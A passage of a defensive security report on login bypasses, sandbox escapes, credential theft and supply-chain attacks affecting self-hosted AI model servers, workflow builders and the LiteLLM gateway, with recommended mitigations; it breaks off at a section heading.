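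LiteLLM treated an empty record as an identity with no restrictions, so any made-up token was enough to list and call the gateway's MCP tools and, through them, reach the services they connect to. A caller with a false key could have more access than a legitimate user with a real one. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 1.84.0 fixes it.

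Wiz, which discovered the flaw, reports that attackers exploited it on Wiz's decoys. The requests Wiz describes carried nonsense tokens, but they were for the list of models, and the flaw is in the MCP endpoint. The senders may only have been testing whether the server checked keys at all.

The developers broke the rule that a server should refuse a request if a check fails or can't finish. Any exception to this rule needs its own check. LiteLLM could have accepted a foreign token only for the one MCP server that would then verify it, and given the caller no LiteLLM identity. Even this would fit badly with the MCP specification, which forbids servers from passing on tokens meant for others. The specification also requires a 401 error for every invalid token, and following this requirement would have prevented the flaw. Developers can test for this kind of mistake by sending an invalid token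 to every endpoint, since tests that use only valid keys will never reach the faulty code.

### A check on the wrong path

Starlette is a Python toolkit for building web services. The popular FastAPI framework and vLLM's HTTP server are both built on it. In January 2026, the security firm X41 D-Sec noticed a flaw in Starlette, later designated CVE-2026-48710, during an unrelated audit.

A web request contains the requested path, such as `/v1/models`, and a Host header with the server's name. Starlette used the path to choose the function that handled the request. It also rebuilt the full URL from the Host header and the path, and made that URL available to the rest of the program. Before version 1.0.1, it accepted characters in the Host header that don't belong in a hostname, so a forged header could make the rebuilt URL appear to have a different path from the one Starlette served.

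That did no harm until a program used the rebuilt address to make a security decision, as vLLM did. vLLM required a key only if the path in the rebuilt address began with `/v1`, so a caller with a forged header could use the protected endpoints without a key. vLLM's advisory, reproduced in *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, treats this as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-48746. It affected every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026).

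vLLM listed the paths that needed a key, but listing the few that didn't would not have prevented the bypass. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) includes a small test program that refuses every request except those for its home page, and a forged header gets past it by making the request look like one for the home page. The mistake in both was to check one path while Starlette served another. Access decisions have to use the same path that the server acts on. X41 D-Sec recommends going further and attaching the check to the function that handles the request, so that no path is involved.

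The severity scores could mislead a team that uses them to decide what to fix first. X41 D-Sec rated the Starlette flaw 7 out of 10 because Starlette alone protects nothing, but the resulting flaw in vLLM scores 9.1. X41 D-Sec also found the same mistake in several other popular open-source projects. LiteLLM seems to be one of the products at risk, because Wiz describes how attackers could combine the Starlette flaw with one in LiteLLM to run commands without logging in, and mentions researchers who link a ransomware group to such attacks.

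### A login in the application or in front of it

vLLM servers behind a reverse proxy that follows the HTTP standard strictly, such as nginx, were not vulnerable, because the proxy rejected the malformed header even if it required no login. The false tokens sent to LiteLLM were in well-formed requests, so a proxy would have forwarded them unless it required its own login.

The main argument for a proxy is that it can require authentication for everything behind it, including endpoints that their developers forgot or chose not to protect. One team can maintain a single login for Ollama, vLLM and MLflow, with a second factor that none of the three would otherwise require. Proxy developers also tend to specialise in handling hostile requests, which is not the main interest of people who write model servers.

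A login inside the application still works if someone bypasses the proxy, and it can take account of what a request means. A proxy checks only the path and method, while MLflow can identify that a request would delete a particular experiment and who created that experiment.

Using both proxy and application authentication can be difficult because both layers often read their credential from the same Authorization header, which has room for only one. A common solution is for the proxy to check the caller's credential and replace it with the application's own key. All requests then reach the application under the same key, so it can no longer give different people different permissions.

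Open WebUI can let a proxy identify users through a trusted header. The proxy adds the employee's email address to each request, and Open WebUI logs that person in without asking for a password. Anyone who can reach Open WebUI without going through the proxy can write the same header and log in as any user. If they choose an administrator, they can run code on the server. This setup is then less secure than having no proxy, because Open WebUI would otherwise have required the intruder to log in.

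Open WebUI's documentation warns about this and tells operators to let only the proxy connect, for example by leaving the container's port unpublished. The proxy must also delete any copy of the header that arrives from outside. If Tailscale, a private network product, shares a network context with Open WebUI, users may by default be able to connect to Open WebUI directly. An access rule that allows only port 443 prevents this.

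An attacker can also bypass a proxy that covers only HTTP by using vLLM's gRPC port, which has no login or encryption and listens on the same address as vLLM's HTTP server. If the proxy and the application parse an unusual path differently, the proxy may approve one request while the application carries out another, much as in the Starlette flaw.

For a model server like vLLM, a proxy with a login and a short list of permitted endpoints probably gives better protection than the built-in key. The key is still worth setting because it takes almost no effort and stops some of the people who reach the port directly. Open WebUI, by contrast, has a good enough login of its own that a company may do better to connect it directly to the identity provider than to rely on a trusted header.

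### Asking questions and deleting models

Permission to query a model should not include permission to delete it, and no login method can guarantee that separation by itself. In the purchasing example, the chat interface and a program that monitors the server should not be able to change the models, since only an administrator needs to do that, and rarely.

Ollama can't separate these callers without a proxy. vLLM requires a key for ordinary questions but not for the endpoint that changes the weights. The same key works for every endpoint that requires one, so if the operator has allowed people to load LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), anyone with the key can load one. vLLM's developers recommend using a proxy or network rule to let only trusted administrators reach the endpoints that change the model.

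Triton can require one secret for inference and another for loading and unloading models. NVIDIA's example requires a secret for the management functions and leaves inference open, which is sensible only if something else identifies the callers. Operators have to set the restriction separately for HTTP and gRPC. NVIDIA still labels the feature beta.

By default, Triton loads its models when it starts and doesn't allow anyone to change them afterwards through its interface. This is safer than relying on any secret to control who can change them. Some Triton models include code that runs with the server's privileges, so permission to load a model can amount to permission to run programs. With the default setting, the server must be restarted for each new model. A company that changes models once a month will hardly notice, though a research team might.

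Open WebUI distinguishes administrators, who can do everything, from users, who can do only what their role and groups allow. Permissions are additive, so putting someone in a group called "restricted" takes nothing away from them. To restrict that person, an administrator first has to reduce the default permissions for everyone. An API key inherits all the permissions of the user who created it, so a script that uses an administrator's key can do everything an administrator can. It is better to give each script its own account with few permissions.

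MLflow's current system, described in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, comes closest to what the purchasing example needs. A permission called USE lets an account call a model through MLflow's gateway but not change or delete anything. EDIT allows changes, and only MANAGE allows deletion. However, every user who logs in can read every experiment and registered model by default. This default is also a minimum, so if an administrator raises it to EDIT, a contractor with only READ on a project can still edit it. Version 3.17 added a DENY permission that overrides the default, although it has no effect on people who administer the whole workspace.

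Permission checks can fail in the same ways as logins. Open WebUI lets administrators limit an API key to certain endpoints. Before version 0.9.0, a caller whose key was barred from the messages endpoint could bypass the limit by sending the key in a different header, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45339* (2026). Open WebUI then accepted the key, ran the model and returned a full answer, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45339* (2026). An operator can check for similar gaps by trying to delete a test model with the chat interface's credential, through every header and port that the product accepts.

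## Workflow builders that run code by design

A stranger who reaches the editor of a workflow builder can usually run any program on the server without exploiting a flaw. That is more access than a stranger usually gets from a model server, where they can use the GPU and perhaps delete models. In the purchasing example, the workflow that drafts the supplier's notice may contain a few lines of an employee's Python, which Langflow has to run to complete the workflow. n8n, Flowise and Kestra also run user-supplied code.

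Remote code execution is about the worst thing a flaw can allow in most software, but workflow builders offer it as an ordinary feature, so the login is the main barrier between a stranger and the server. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) called four earlier vulnerability reports against Langflow "questionable" because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had a password or that nobody had set one. In either case, the attacker could run code anyway. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray. Sunkavally, who works for Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated penetration testing, wanted to know what a stranger could do to Langflow with the login turned on.

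### Langflow's open endpoints

Sunkavally found a possible vulnerability in a few minutes. Langflow's endpoint for checking users' Python code, `/api/v1/validate/code`, required no login. It only loaded the function definitions in the submitted code to see whether Python accepted them. Python doesn't run the body of a function until something calls it, but it immediately evaluates some other parts of the definition, including the default values of its inputs, and those parts can contain any instruction. A stranger could use them to run commands and read the server's environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts, which included the administrator's name and password.

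Langflow 1.3.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in March 2025, when it was about two years old, by requiring a login to use the endpoint. After the fix, the endpoint still ran code, but only for users who could already do so by editing a workflow.

Some Langflow endpoints can't require a login, because an owner can make a flow (Langflow's word for a workflow) public so that visitors can chat with it without an account. The endpoint `/api/v1/build_public_tmp/{flow_id}/flow` assembles the public flow from the parts in Langflow's database. According to Corgea's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, a copy of the project's advisory, the endpoint also accepted a complete flow from the visitor and used it instead of the stored one. The visitor's flow could contain Python, and Langflow ran some of it while assembling the flow, before the flow started.

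The Langflow project disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, in March 2026. The flaw's discoverer explains on HackerNoon that an attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which people could find in shared chatbot links. Adding a login would have stopped the attack but defeated the purpose of public flows. The advisory therefore recommended that the endpoint stop accepting flows from visitors. NVD (2026) lists every version before 1.9.0 as affected.

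Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on decoy Langflow servers that began about 20 hours after the advisory. Over two days the company recorded attempts from six IP addresses, four of which sent the same test and probably belonged to one operator. The most thorough intruder copied the environment variables and searched for databases and settings files. On a real server these often contain database passwords and cloud account keys, which may let the intruder reach those systems without going through Langflow.

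By July, the same endpoint had another serious flaw. Langflow now had a list of code-running components that public flows could not use, but the list was incomplete. IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, names three missing components, including CSVAgent, in *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026). In August, Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reported a similar failure in an endpoint that lets other agents call Langflow. If an operator had published an agent that required no login, anyone could bypass the restrictions on running code.

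### A login that admits everyone

In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported attacks on Langflow's file upload endpoint, `/api/v2/files`. Langflow stored each file under the name the sender gave it and didn't check whether that name pointed to a different folder. This flaw, CVE-2026-5027, let a user write a file almost anywhere on the server. Corgea's *Langflow has an Arbitrary File Write (RCE) via v2 API* describes what seems to be the same flaw under the number CVE-2026-33309. An attacker can use the flaw to run code by planting a Python component for Langflow to load, or by adding an SSH key to the server's list of authorized keys.

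Langflow's developers had already tried to fix this kind of problem in version 1.7.1, which checked file names in web addresses. But an upload carries its file name in the form data, where the check didn't apply. A check in the storage code, which every file passes through, would have covered both.

The upload endpoint required a login, but Langflow's automatic login was on by default and gave any visitor an administrator's session. VulnCheck, which detected the attacks, said one request was enough to get that session. The same default made the public-flow flaw easier to exploit, since a stranger could create a public flow instead of looking for one. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes a warning in Langflow's code that the setting "should only be used in development environments". It was still on by default in version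 1.12.8, but version 1.13.0, released in October 2026, turned it off.

Turning off automatic login didn't always solve the problem. IBM's July bulletin describes a default administrator login that Langflow enforced at startup even when the operator had configured a different one. Another flaw let strangers use the profile picture endpoint to read files, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key can presumably forge a token for any account. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 addresses trying to exploit this flaw in the second half of August, although version 1.7.1 had already fixed it. Upgrading doesn't cancel a stolen key, so the operator has to replace the key as well.

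### Why the flaws recur

These flaws are in unrelated parts of Langflow, from the code checker to the profile pictures, but they are all so serious because Langflow has no sandbox and runs any Python that reaches it. Most of the fixes closed only one route to running code, and new features can add more. In late October, IBM disclosed two more flaws that attackers could exploit without an account and that affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. In its bulletin, IBM describes one flaw as code execution through the listing of MCP tools.

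Attackers exploit these mistakes. According to The Hacker News, six Langflow flaws were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue by the end of October. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which attackers could exploit without an account.

Langflow's long list of flaws may reflect close scrutiny rather than unusually careless developers. On one day in October, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws, which suggests that somebody was searching the code systematically. A product with fewer reports may have had less scrutiny. But Langflow's design makes ordinary mistakes very damaging. A missing check on a file name is a common error that would do much less harm if workflow code ran somewhere without access to the server's files and keys.

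### n8n and Flowise

n8n and Flowise put at least some user code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to let a workflow transform data without controlling the server. Their serious flaws therefore fall into two groups. Some let in people who had no account, and others let people with an account escape the sandbox.

| Flaw | Product | What the attacker needed | What went wrong | Fixed in |
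|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21858 | n8n | No account, but a suitable public form | A visitor could make a workflow read the server's own files | 1.121.0 |
| CVE-2025-58434 | Flowise | No account, but a user's email address | The password-reset function gave the reset token to whoever asked | 3.0.6 |
| CVE-2025-8943 | Flowise | No account on a default installation | A feature for adding MCP servers could start any program | 3.0.1 made a login the default |
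| CVE-2025-59528 | Flowise | At most an API key | Flowise ran the settings for an MCP server as JavaScript, outside any sandbox | 3.0.6 |
| CVE-2025-68613 | n8n | An account that can edit workflows | Expressions, the short formulas in workflow fields, escaped the sandbox | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | n8n | An account that can edit workflows | Expressions escaped again, in spite of the previous fix | 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 |
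| CVE-2025-68668 | n8n | An account that can edit workflows | Python code escaped its sandbox | 2.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-34267 | Flowise | An account | Browser-automation libraries inside the sandbox could start programs outside it | 3.0.8, unless the operator allows built-in libraries |

An attacker who gets in without an account may not need to escape a sandbox. Cyera, which discovered CVE-2026-21858, used a public form to read n8n's database and encryption key, then forged an administrator's session. It then used n8n's ordinary command feature to run commands on the server.

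Sandbox escapes matter most in companies where many people have accounts. If 200 employees can edit n8n workflows, one stolen password can expose every credential stored in the product. Severity scores don't clearly separate flaws that require an account from those that don't. CVE-2025-68613, which requires one, scores 9.9, and CVE-2026-21858, which doesn't, scores 10. Censys found that three quarters of exposed n8n servers ran a release with a critical flaw, but that figure doesn't separate the two types either. A team with an exposed server should first fix the flaws that require no account, while a team with a private server and many users has less reason to put off fixing flaws that require one.

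The two expression flaws in n8n appeared roughly two months apart. Sandboxes inside a programming language are hard to secure because there are usually many ways to reach the same forbidden function. Since version 2.0, n8n by default runs code from its code-writing step in a separate process and disables the step that executes shell commands. A separate process is a stronger boundary than a list of forbidden words, particularly if the operator runs it in its own container.

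### The Kestra intrusion

Kestra schedules workflows and runs them on programs called workers. In August 2026, Microsoft described an attack in which an intruder bypassed the login on a Kestra installation, then ran a cryptocurrency miner and searched for other systems' secrets.

Kestra requires a login for its API, except for a page of public settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49869 Detail*, the software recognised that page by only the end of the requested path. Users choose the last part of many Kestra paths, for example when they name a workflow, so anyone who picked the right name could create and start a workflow without logging in. vLLM's login had a similar weakness because it also used the text of an address to decide whether a request needed a key.

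CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49869*, a Croatian copy of the record, adds that Kestra's script plugins are on by default and that the code runs as root inside the worker's container. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the flaw, and on September 2 CISA listed it as exploited, according to CyberExperts. INCIBE lists what looks like the same flaw under another number, CVE-2026-53576, so a team that searches its scan results for only one number could miss it.

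Microsoft concludes "with high confidence" from later activity that the intruder probably used this bypass, but it didn't observe the bypass itself. It did observe two command-line sessions that started from Kestra workflows within a short time. The first did little. In the second, the intruder found the Docker socket inside the container and used it to read the settings of the other containers on the machine. The intruder then downloaded a miner from its public release page, renamed it and ran it in the background.

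Later, another workflow downloaded a script that collected more data. It saved the results in Kestra's key-value store, where workflows normally keep small pieces of information between runs. An investigator who looked only for suspicious files on the disk could miss the results.

### What the Docker socket grants

Programs send instructions to Docker through the Docker socket, a special file usually located at `/var/run/docker.sock`. The Docker daemon, which carries out these instructions, normally runs as root on the host. If an operator mounts the socket in a container, programs in that container can give Docker any instruction that a host administrator could.

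One instruction returns a container's full settings, including the environment variables through which many products receive their passwords and keys. If the purchasing company ran Kestra and LiteLLM on one machine, an intruder in Kestra could read LiteLLM's master key and database password without connecting to LiteLLM.

Another instruction starts a new container, and the caller can give that container access to the host's entire disk, which amounts to full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't report that the intruder did this, but the socket would normally have allowed it. Mounting the socket as read-only doesn't help, because that setting protects the file from changes but doesn't restrict the instructions programs send through it.

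The operator in Microsoft's case may not have chosen this risk deliberately, since INCIBE notes that Kestra's official Docker Compose file mounts the Docker socket. Kestra needs access to Docker to run each task in a separate container, but an intruder can use the same access to escape those containers.

### Isolating workflow tasks

No single change would have prevented everything that happened at this installation, and some would have affected only one stage. The table shows what each change would have done if the operator had made only that one.

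| Layer | Effect in the Kestra case | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate editors from runners | Stops the malicious workflow, if the running server accepts no edits from the network | Quick fixes to live workflows |
| Run each task in a disposable container with no socket or host privileges | Blocks access to other containers' secrets and limits mining to the life of the task | Tasks that build or start containers; files that stay between runs; some speed |
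| Give each workflow its own credentials | Doesn't block the theft, but each stolen secret opens less | Shared connections that anyone can reuse |
| Disable public flow sharing | Probably nothing, since the intruder used a login bypass | Demonstrations and chatbots that need no account |

Assigning roles is not enough to separate editors from runners. An attacker who bypasses the login can also bypass any permission check that depends on it, so a "viewer" role in Kestra would probably not have helped. It is safer to edit workflows on a private server and copy approved versions to a second server that runs them. The second server can accept data for existing workflows but not new workflows.

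Roles inside Langflow are especially weak. Langflow can block custom code, but IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes how logged-in users could bypass those restrictions. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reports that they could also bypass the scanning of code written by Langflow's AI assistant. Sunkavally wondered why Langflow distinguishes administrators from regular users when both can run code on the server. Teams that don't trust each other therefore need separate installations, which use more memory, need more maintenance and prevent the teams from sharing workflows with a click.

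Disposable containers only help if a workflow can't opt out of them. The Kestra bypass that Microsoft describes involves the Process runner, which runs a task directly in the worker's own environment. If an operator sets up isolated containers but leaves this runner available, the server is protected from careless colleagues but not from an intruder, who will choose the Process runner. The restriction has to be in the server's configuration, where people who write workflows can't change it.

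The service that starts the containers needs broad privileges, so it should run outside the workflow builder, preferably on a different machine from the gateway and the databases, and accept only a narrow set of requests. For example, it might let a workflow choose its code and input but not which disks to mount. A filter in front of the Docker socket can enforce some of these limits, but it protects very little if it allows callers to create containers with any settings.

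Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw may let a task escape its container. That risk is probably acceptable for code that employees write. A company that runs code from customers or strangers should put it in virtual machines, which start more slowly but have their own kernels.

Separate credentials would have made the secrets less useful to the Kestra intruder, who could still have read the other containers' settings. In the purchasing example, the notice workflow needs to read one folder of contracts and send email from one address. If its credentials allow only that, a thief can't use them to open the payroll files, and the company can revoke them without stopping every other workflow. Separate credentials take more administration, and employees have to request access for each new workflow instead of picking an existing connection from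 a list.

Disabling public flows would have mattered much more for Langflow than for Kestra. Sysdig recommended disabling them to operators who could not upgrade immediately. This works only if automatic login is also off, because a stranger with an administrator's session can create another public flow. A company that wants a public chatbot can put a small web page in front of the workflow and give that page its own key. The page passes on only the visitor's question, so the visitor cannot submit a workflow. Visitors don't need an account, but someone has to build and maintain the page.

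## Gateways and the keys they hold

Workflow builders collect credentials because their workflows need them, while a gateway exists largely to hold credentials. In the purchasing example, a stolen virtual key gives an intruder one caller's access, but taking over LiteLLM gives them the real key for every model provider the company pays.

### Where the keys are during a request

LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes what happens between a caller's request and the provider's response. The table adds the secrets involved at each step in a typical installation.

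| Step | What the gateway does | Secrets involved |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Reads its settings and connects to Postgres | Master key, salt key, database password and often provider keys, all in environment variables |
| Login | Looks up the virtual key in a cache, then in the database, and checks its budget | The caller's virtual key, in the request header |
| Rate limits | Checks the limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server | None |
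| Forwarding | Chooses a provider, attaches that provider's key and sends the request | Provider key, readable in memory |
| Accounting | Records the cost after the caller has the answer | None, though the logs may contain prompts |

Ordinary questions don't involve the master key, but the key is in the same process as everything else. Unless the operator sets a separate password, the master key is also the password for the administration pages, according to LiteLLM, so administrators end up typing it into browsers.

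An operator can supply a provider key as an environment variable or enter it on a web page. LiteLLM encrypts keys entered on the web page and stores them in Postgres. It derives the encryption key from the salt key, which has to stay secret, although salts in cryptography usually aren't. If the operator hasn't set a salt key, LiteLLM uses the master key.

This encryption protects the provider keys if somebody steals a database backup. It does little against an intruder on the gateway, who can read both the encrypted keys and the salt key. LiteLLM reloads stored models and credentials every 30 seconds by default, according to its *Production Best Practices*, so the decrypted keys are probably in memory even when nobody is using the gateway.

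LiteLLM doesn't encrypt its logs or cached prompts, and keys can accidentally end up in the logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails (filters that screen prompts and answers) had caused it to log callers' Authorization headers. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could have read the keys in those headers.

### Running commands with an ordinary key

Some MCP servers are local programs, which LiteLLM starts by running a command. LiteLLM lets people test a new MCP server before saving it, and the two endpoints for this test contained the flaw CVE-2026-42271. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the endpoints ran commands sent by the caller, using the gateway's privileges. They checked that the caller had a valid key but not that they were an administrator. Anyone with a virtual key for the chat interface could therefore run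 programs on the gateway's server.

The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on June 8, 2026. The fix limited the test endpoints to administrators, as the endpoint for saving an MCP server already was, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Operators who can't upgrade can block `/mcp-rest/test/connection` and `/mcp-rest/test/tools/list` at a reverse proxy.

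LiteLLM also described a weakness in these endpoints under another number, CVE-2026-30623. The flaw alone can't be exploited without a key, as LiteLLM told users, but combined with the Starlette header flaw, CVE-2026-48710, it let people without a key run commands on some installations. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixes both.

### The LiteLLM intrusion

Microsoft described three intrusions in August 2026, including the Kestra intrusion and one on a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has "high confidence" that the LiteLLM intruder probably got in through the exposed gateway. It is less certain how, but calls the evidence "consistent with" the combination of CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw.

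1. Commands started from the gateway's own process. They read its environment variables, picked out the master key, provider keys, passwords and database address, and sent them to the intruder's server. If one method of sending failed, the code tried another.
2. The gateway downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary system service and ran it from a temporary folder.
3. The program looked for administrator rights, open ports and other intruders' cryptocurrency miners.
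4. The intruder adjusted the processor settings for mining and removed the scheduled jobs that restarted rival miners.
5. A short Python program used the stolen database address to connect to Postgres. It copied the tables of models and virtual keys and sent them out in small pieces.
6. The intruder added an SSH key to a service account so that they could return, and marked files as unchangeable to make them harder to delete.

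The miner was probably the easiest part to notice, because it slowed the server down. An owner who removed only the miner would have left the SSH key in place and the stolen provider keys valid.

Microsoft doesn't report whether the intruder decrypted the provider keys in the copied tables. Decrypting them would require the salt key, which is normally among the same environment variables. The virtual keys may have been less useful. LiteLLM identifies them in its logs by a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse, and if the table stores only hashes, nobody can log in with a copy of it.

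### A flaw in the key check

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-42208 without a valid key because the flaw was in the code that checked keys. To look up a caller's key, affected versions of LiteLLM inserted it directly into the text of a database query. A caller could therefore send a "key" containing database instructions, and the database would carry them out. This is called SQL injection. LiteLLM had omitted the usual defence here, which is to pass the caller's value separately from the query so that the database treats it only as data.

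INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) warns that an attacker could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. An attacker who read it would get the provider keys in encrypted form, so a separate salt key would still have given some protection. Changing the database could be worse, since the attacker might be able to give their own key more permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

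The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM's *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, advises operators of exposed gateways to check their Postgres query history for signs of an attack, which is possible only if the database kept one. A long master key and careful budgets were no defence, because the injection happened before LiteLLM had identified the caller. A private network or a reverse proxy with its own login would have kept strangers from reaching the flaw.

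### Intercepting new keys in RAGFlow

Microsoft's remaining case involved RAGFlow, a product that answers questions from a company's documents. RAGFlow stores the keys for the model providers that each customer or team has set up, though it isn't a gateway. Microsoft again has high confidence that the intruder probably entered through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, allowed code to run. The RAGFlow server first fetched a web address the intruder had supplied, and several days later the intruder ran code on the server.

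The code altered a file that RAGFlow loads at startup, so that hidden code ran inside the application. Whenever someone entered a provider's details, the hidden code sent the key, the model's name and the provider's address to the intruder. It suppressed its own errors, so RAGFlow kept working normally. Microsoft saw no miner on this server.

Encrypting the stored keys would not have helped, because the theft happened before RAGFlow stored them. A company that suspected a leak and entered a new key from its provider into the same RAGFlow server would have given the intruder that key too. Companies have to rebuild the server before entering a new key. A read-only file system for the container would have made the startup file much harder to alter.

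### The compromised LiteLLM package

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to the compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, five days earlier. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build process, and the attackers obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM's packages.

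The malicious versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Closing inbound ports did not prevent this, because the victim's machine downloaded the malicious code itself. A developer's laptop or a build server could lose its credentials without ever running a gateway. Limits on outbound connections could have stopped the stolen data from leaving.

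LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 downloads, even if every install fetched a malicious version. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

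PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs didn't specify a version and took the newest. LiteLLM's official container image did specify its versions and was unaffected. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions, but it would also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets security updates through.

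Pinning a version also carries risk. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it had two serious flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-42208, which became public within weeks. A team that followed the advice and did not upgrade later remained vulnerable to both.

It happened again on October 21, 2026, when LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. This time the malicious version also went to LiteLLM's container registries, so the official image was no longer a safe alternative. Checking the signature would not have caught it, because the signature correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's release system. A cooldown would have helped, since LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day.

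### What a stolen key costs

Suppose a company has 50 callers. They could all share one provider key with no spending limit, or each could have a virtual key capped at $200 a month. A thief can use $500 worth of model time an hour, and the company takes 48 hours to notice. These numbers are invented.

| What happens | One shared provider key, no cap | 50 virtual keys, $200 cap each |
|---|---|---|
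| One caller's key leaks | $24,000, and the company must replace the key in 50 places | About $200 at most, and the company deletes one key |
| The gateway falls | $24,000, if the shared key passes through a gateway | $24,000 |
| The gateway falls, but the provider limits the account to $10,000 a month | $10,000 at most | $10,000 at most |

Virtual keys cut the loss from one leaked key by more than 99%, but they make no difference once an attacker compromises the gateway. The attacker can take the provider's key and connect to the provider directly, where the $200 caps don't apply. A company whose gateway holds keys for three providers could lose three times as much.

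If the provider offers a spending limit, it still works after an attacker compromises the gateway. A limit of $10,000 suits this company because its 50 callers, each capped at $200, can't normally spend more than that. But a thief who uses up the limit also cuts off all 50 callers until the company raises it or replaces the key.

Spending can also slightly exceed LiteLLM's caps, because it records the cost of a request only after answering it. LiteLLM recommends writing these costs to the database once a minute, and at $500 an hour, a minute's delay would allow about $8 of overspending. A thief who sends many requests at once could exceed the cap by more, since they may all pass the budget check before LiteLLM has counted any of them. Limiting requests per minute reduces this overspending. Companies that run several copies of the gateway also need Redis to share spending totals between them.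 Without it, each copy enforces budgets separately, according to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, so three copies might let a thief spend about $600.

### Secret stores and short-lived credentials

Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. A secret store is a separate service that gives credentials to approved programs and records each request. LiteLLM's *Secret Managers Overview* lists five supported stores, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

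The benefit depends on how the secrets get from the store to the gateway. LiteLLM's sample setup for Kubernetes puts the provider key, master key, salt key and database password in a Kubernetes secret, then passes them to the gateway as environment variables. This keeps them out of the source code, but Microsoft's intruder would still have found them in the environment variables.

If the gateway fetches provider keys directly from the store, the keys don't need to be in its environment. An intruder can still use the gateway's access to request them, or read them from memory, as intruders did with the master key on Wiz's decoys. But the company gains a record of which secrets the gateway requested and when, which helps it decide which ones to replace.

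Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. LiteLLM can give virtual keys an expiry date, and a company can require all of them to expire within a set period, such as seven days. The rule has to cover edits as well as new keys, because one of LiteLLM's checks runs only when somebody creates a key, so a user can remove the expiry date afterward. LiteLLM can also keep an old key valid for a while after replacing it. This is convenient for routine changes, but it shouldn't be used after a theft because the stolen key would keep working.

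Provider keys often have no expiry date. Even if they expired, an intruder who still controlled the gateway could take each new one. LiteLLM's own releases suggest the limits of short-lived credentials. After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. That makes a stolen token much less useful, but the malicious release in October came from the release system itself.

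The salt key is the hardest secret to replace. LiteLLM warns operators never to change it after storing credentials, because LiteLLM could no longer decrypt those credentials. After an intrusion, the safest course is probably to build a new gateway with a new salt key and enter new provider keys there. If the company keeps the old salt key, the intruder can use it to decrypt any later copy of the database.

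### A private database

Postgres doesn't need to be reachable from the internet, and Microsoft recommends putting it behind a private address with a strict firewall. That way, someone who finds the database password in a leaked settings file can't use it from outside. But this isolation would not have stopped the theft in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, because the intruder connected from the gateway, which must reach the database. The SQL injection flaw also worked through the gateway's connection.

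Restricting the gateway's database account to the tables it needs protects any other data on the same database server. It doesn't protect the tables of models and keys, which the intruder copied, because the gateway needs to read them. Storing less may be more effective. A company that doesn't need records of prompts and answers can stop LiteLLM from writing them, so that they can't be stolen from the database.

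High availability can conflict with authentication. LiteLLM can be configured to keep accepting requests when its database is unreachable, assigning a restricted identity to callers whose keys it can't check. LiteLLM warns operators to use this setting only on a private network. On an exposed gateway, a database failure could let strangers use the company's models.

### Alerts when the gateway starts a shell

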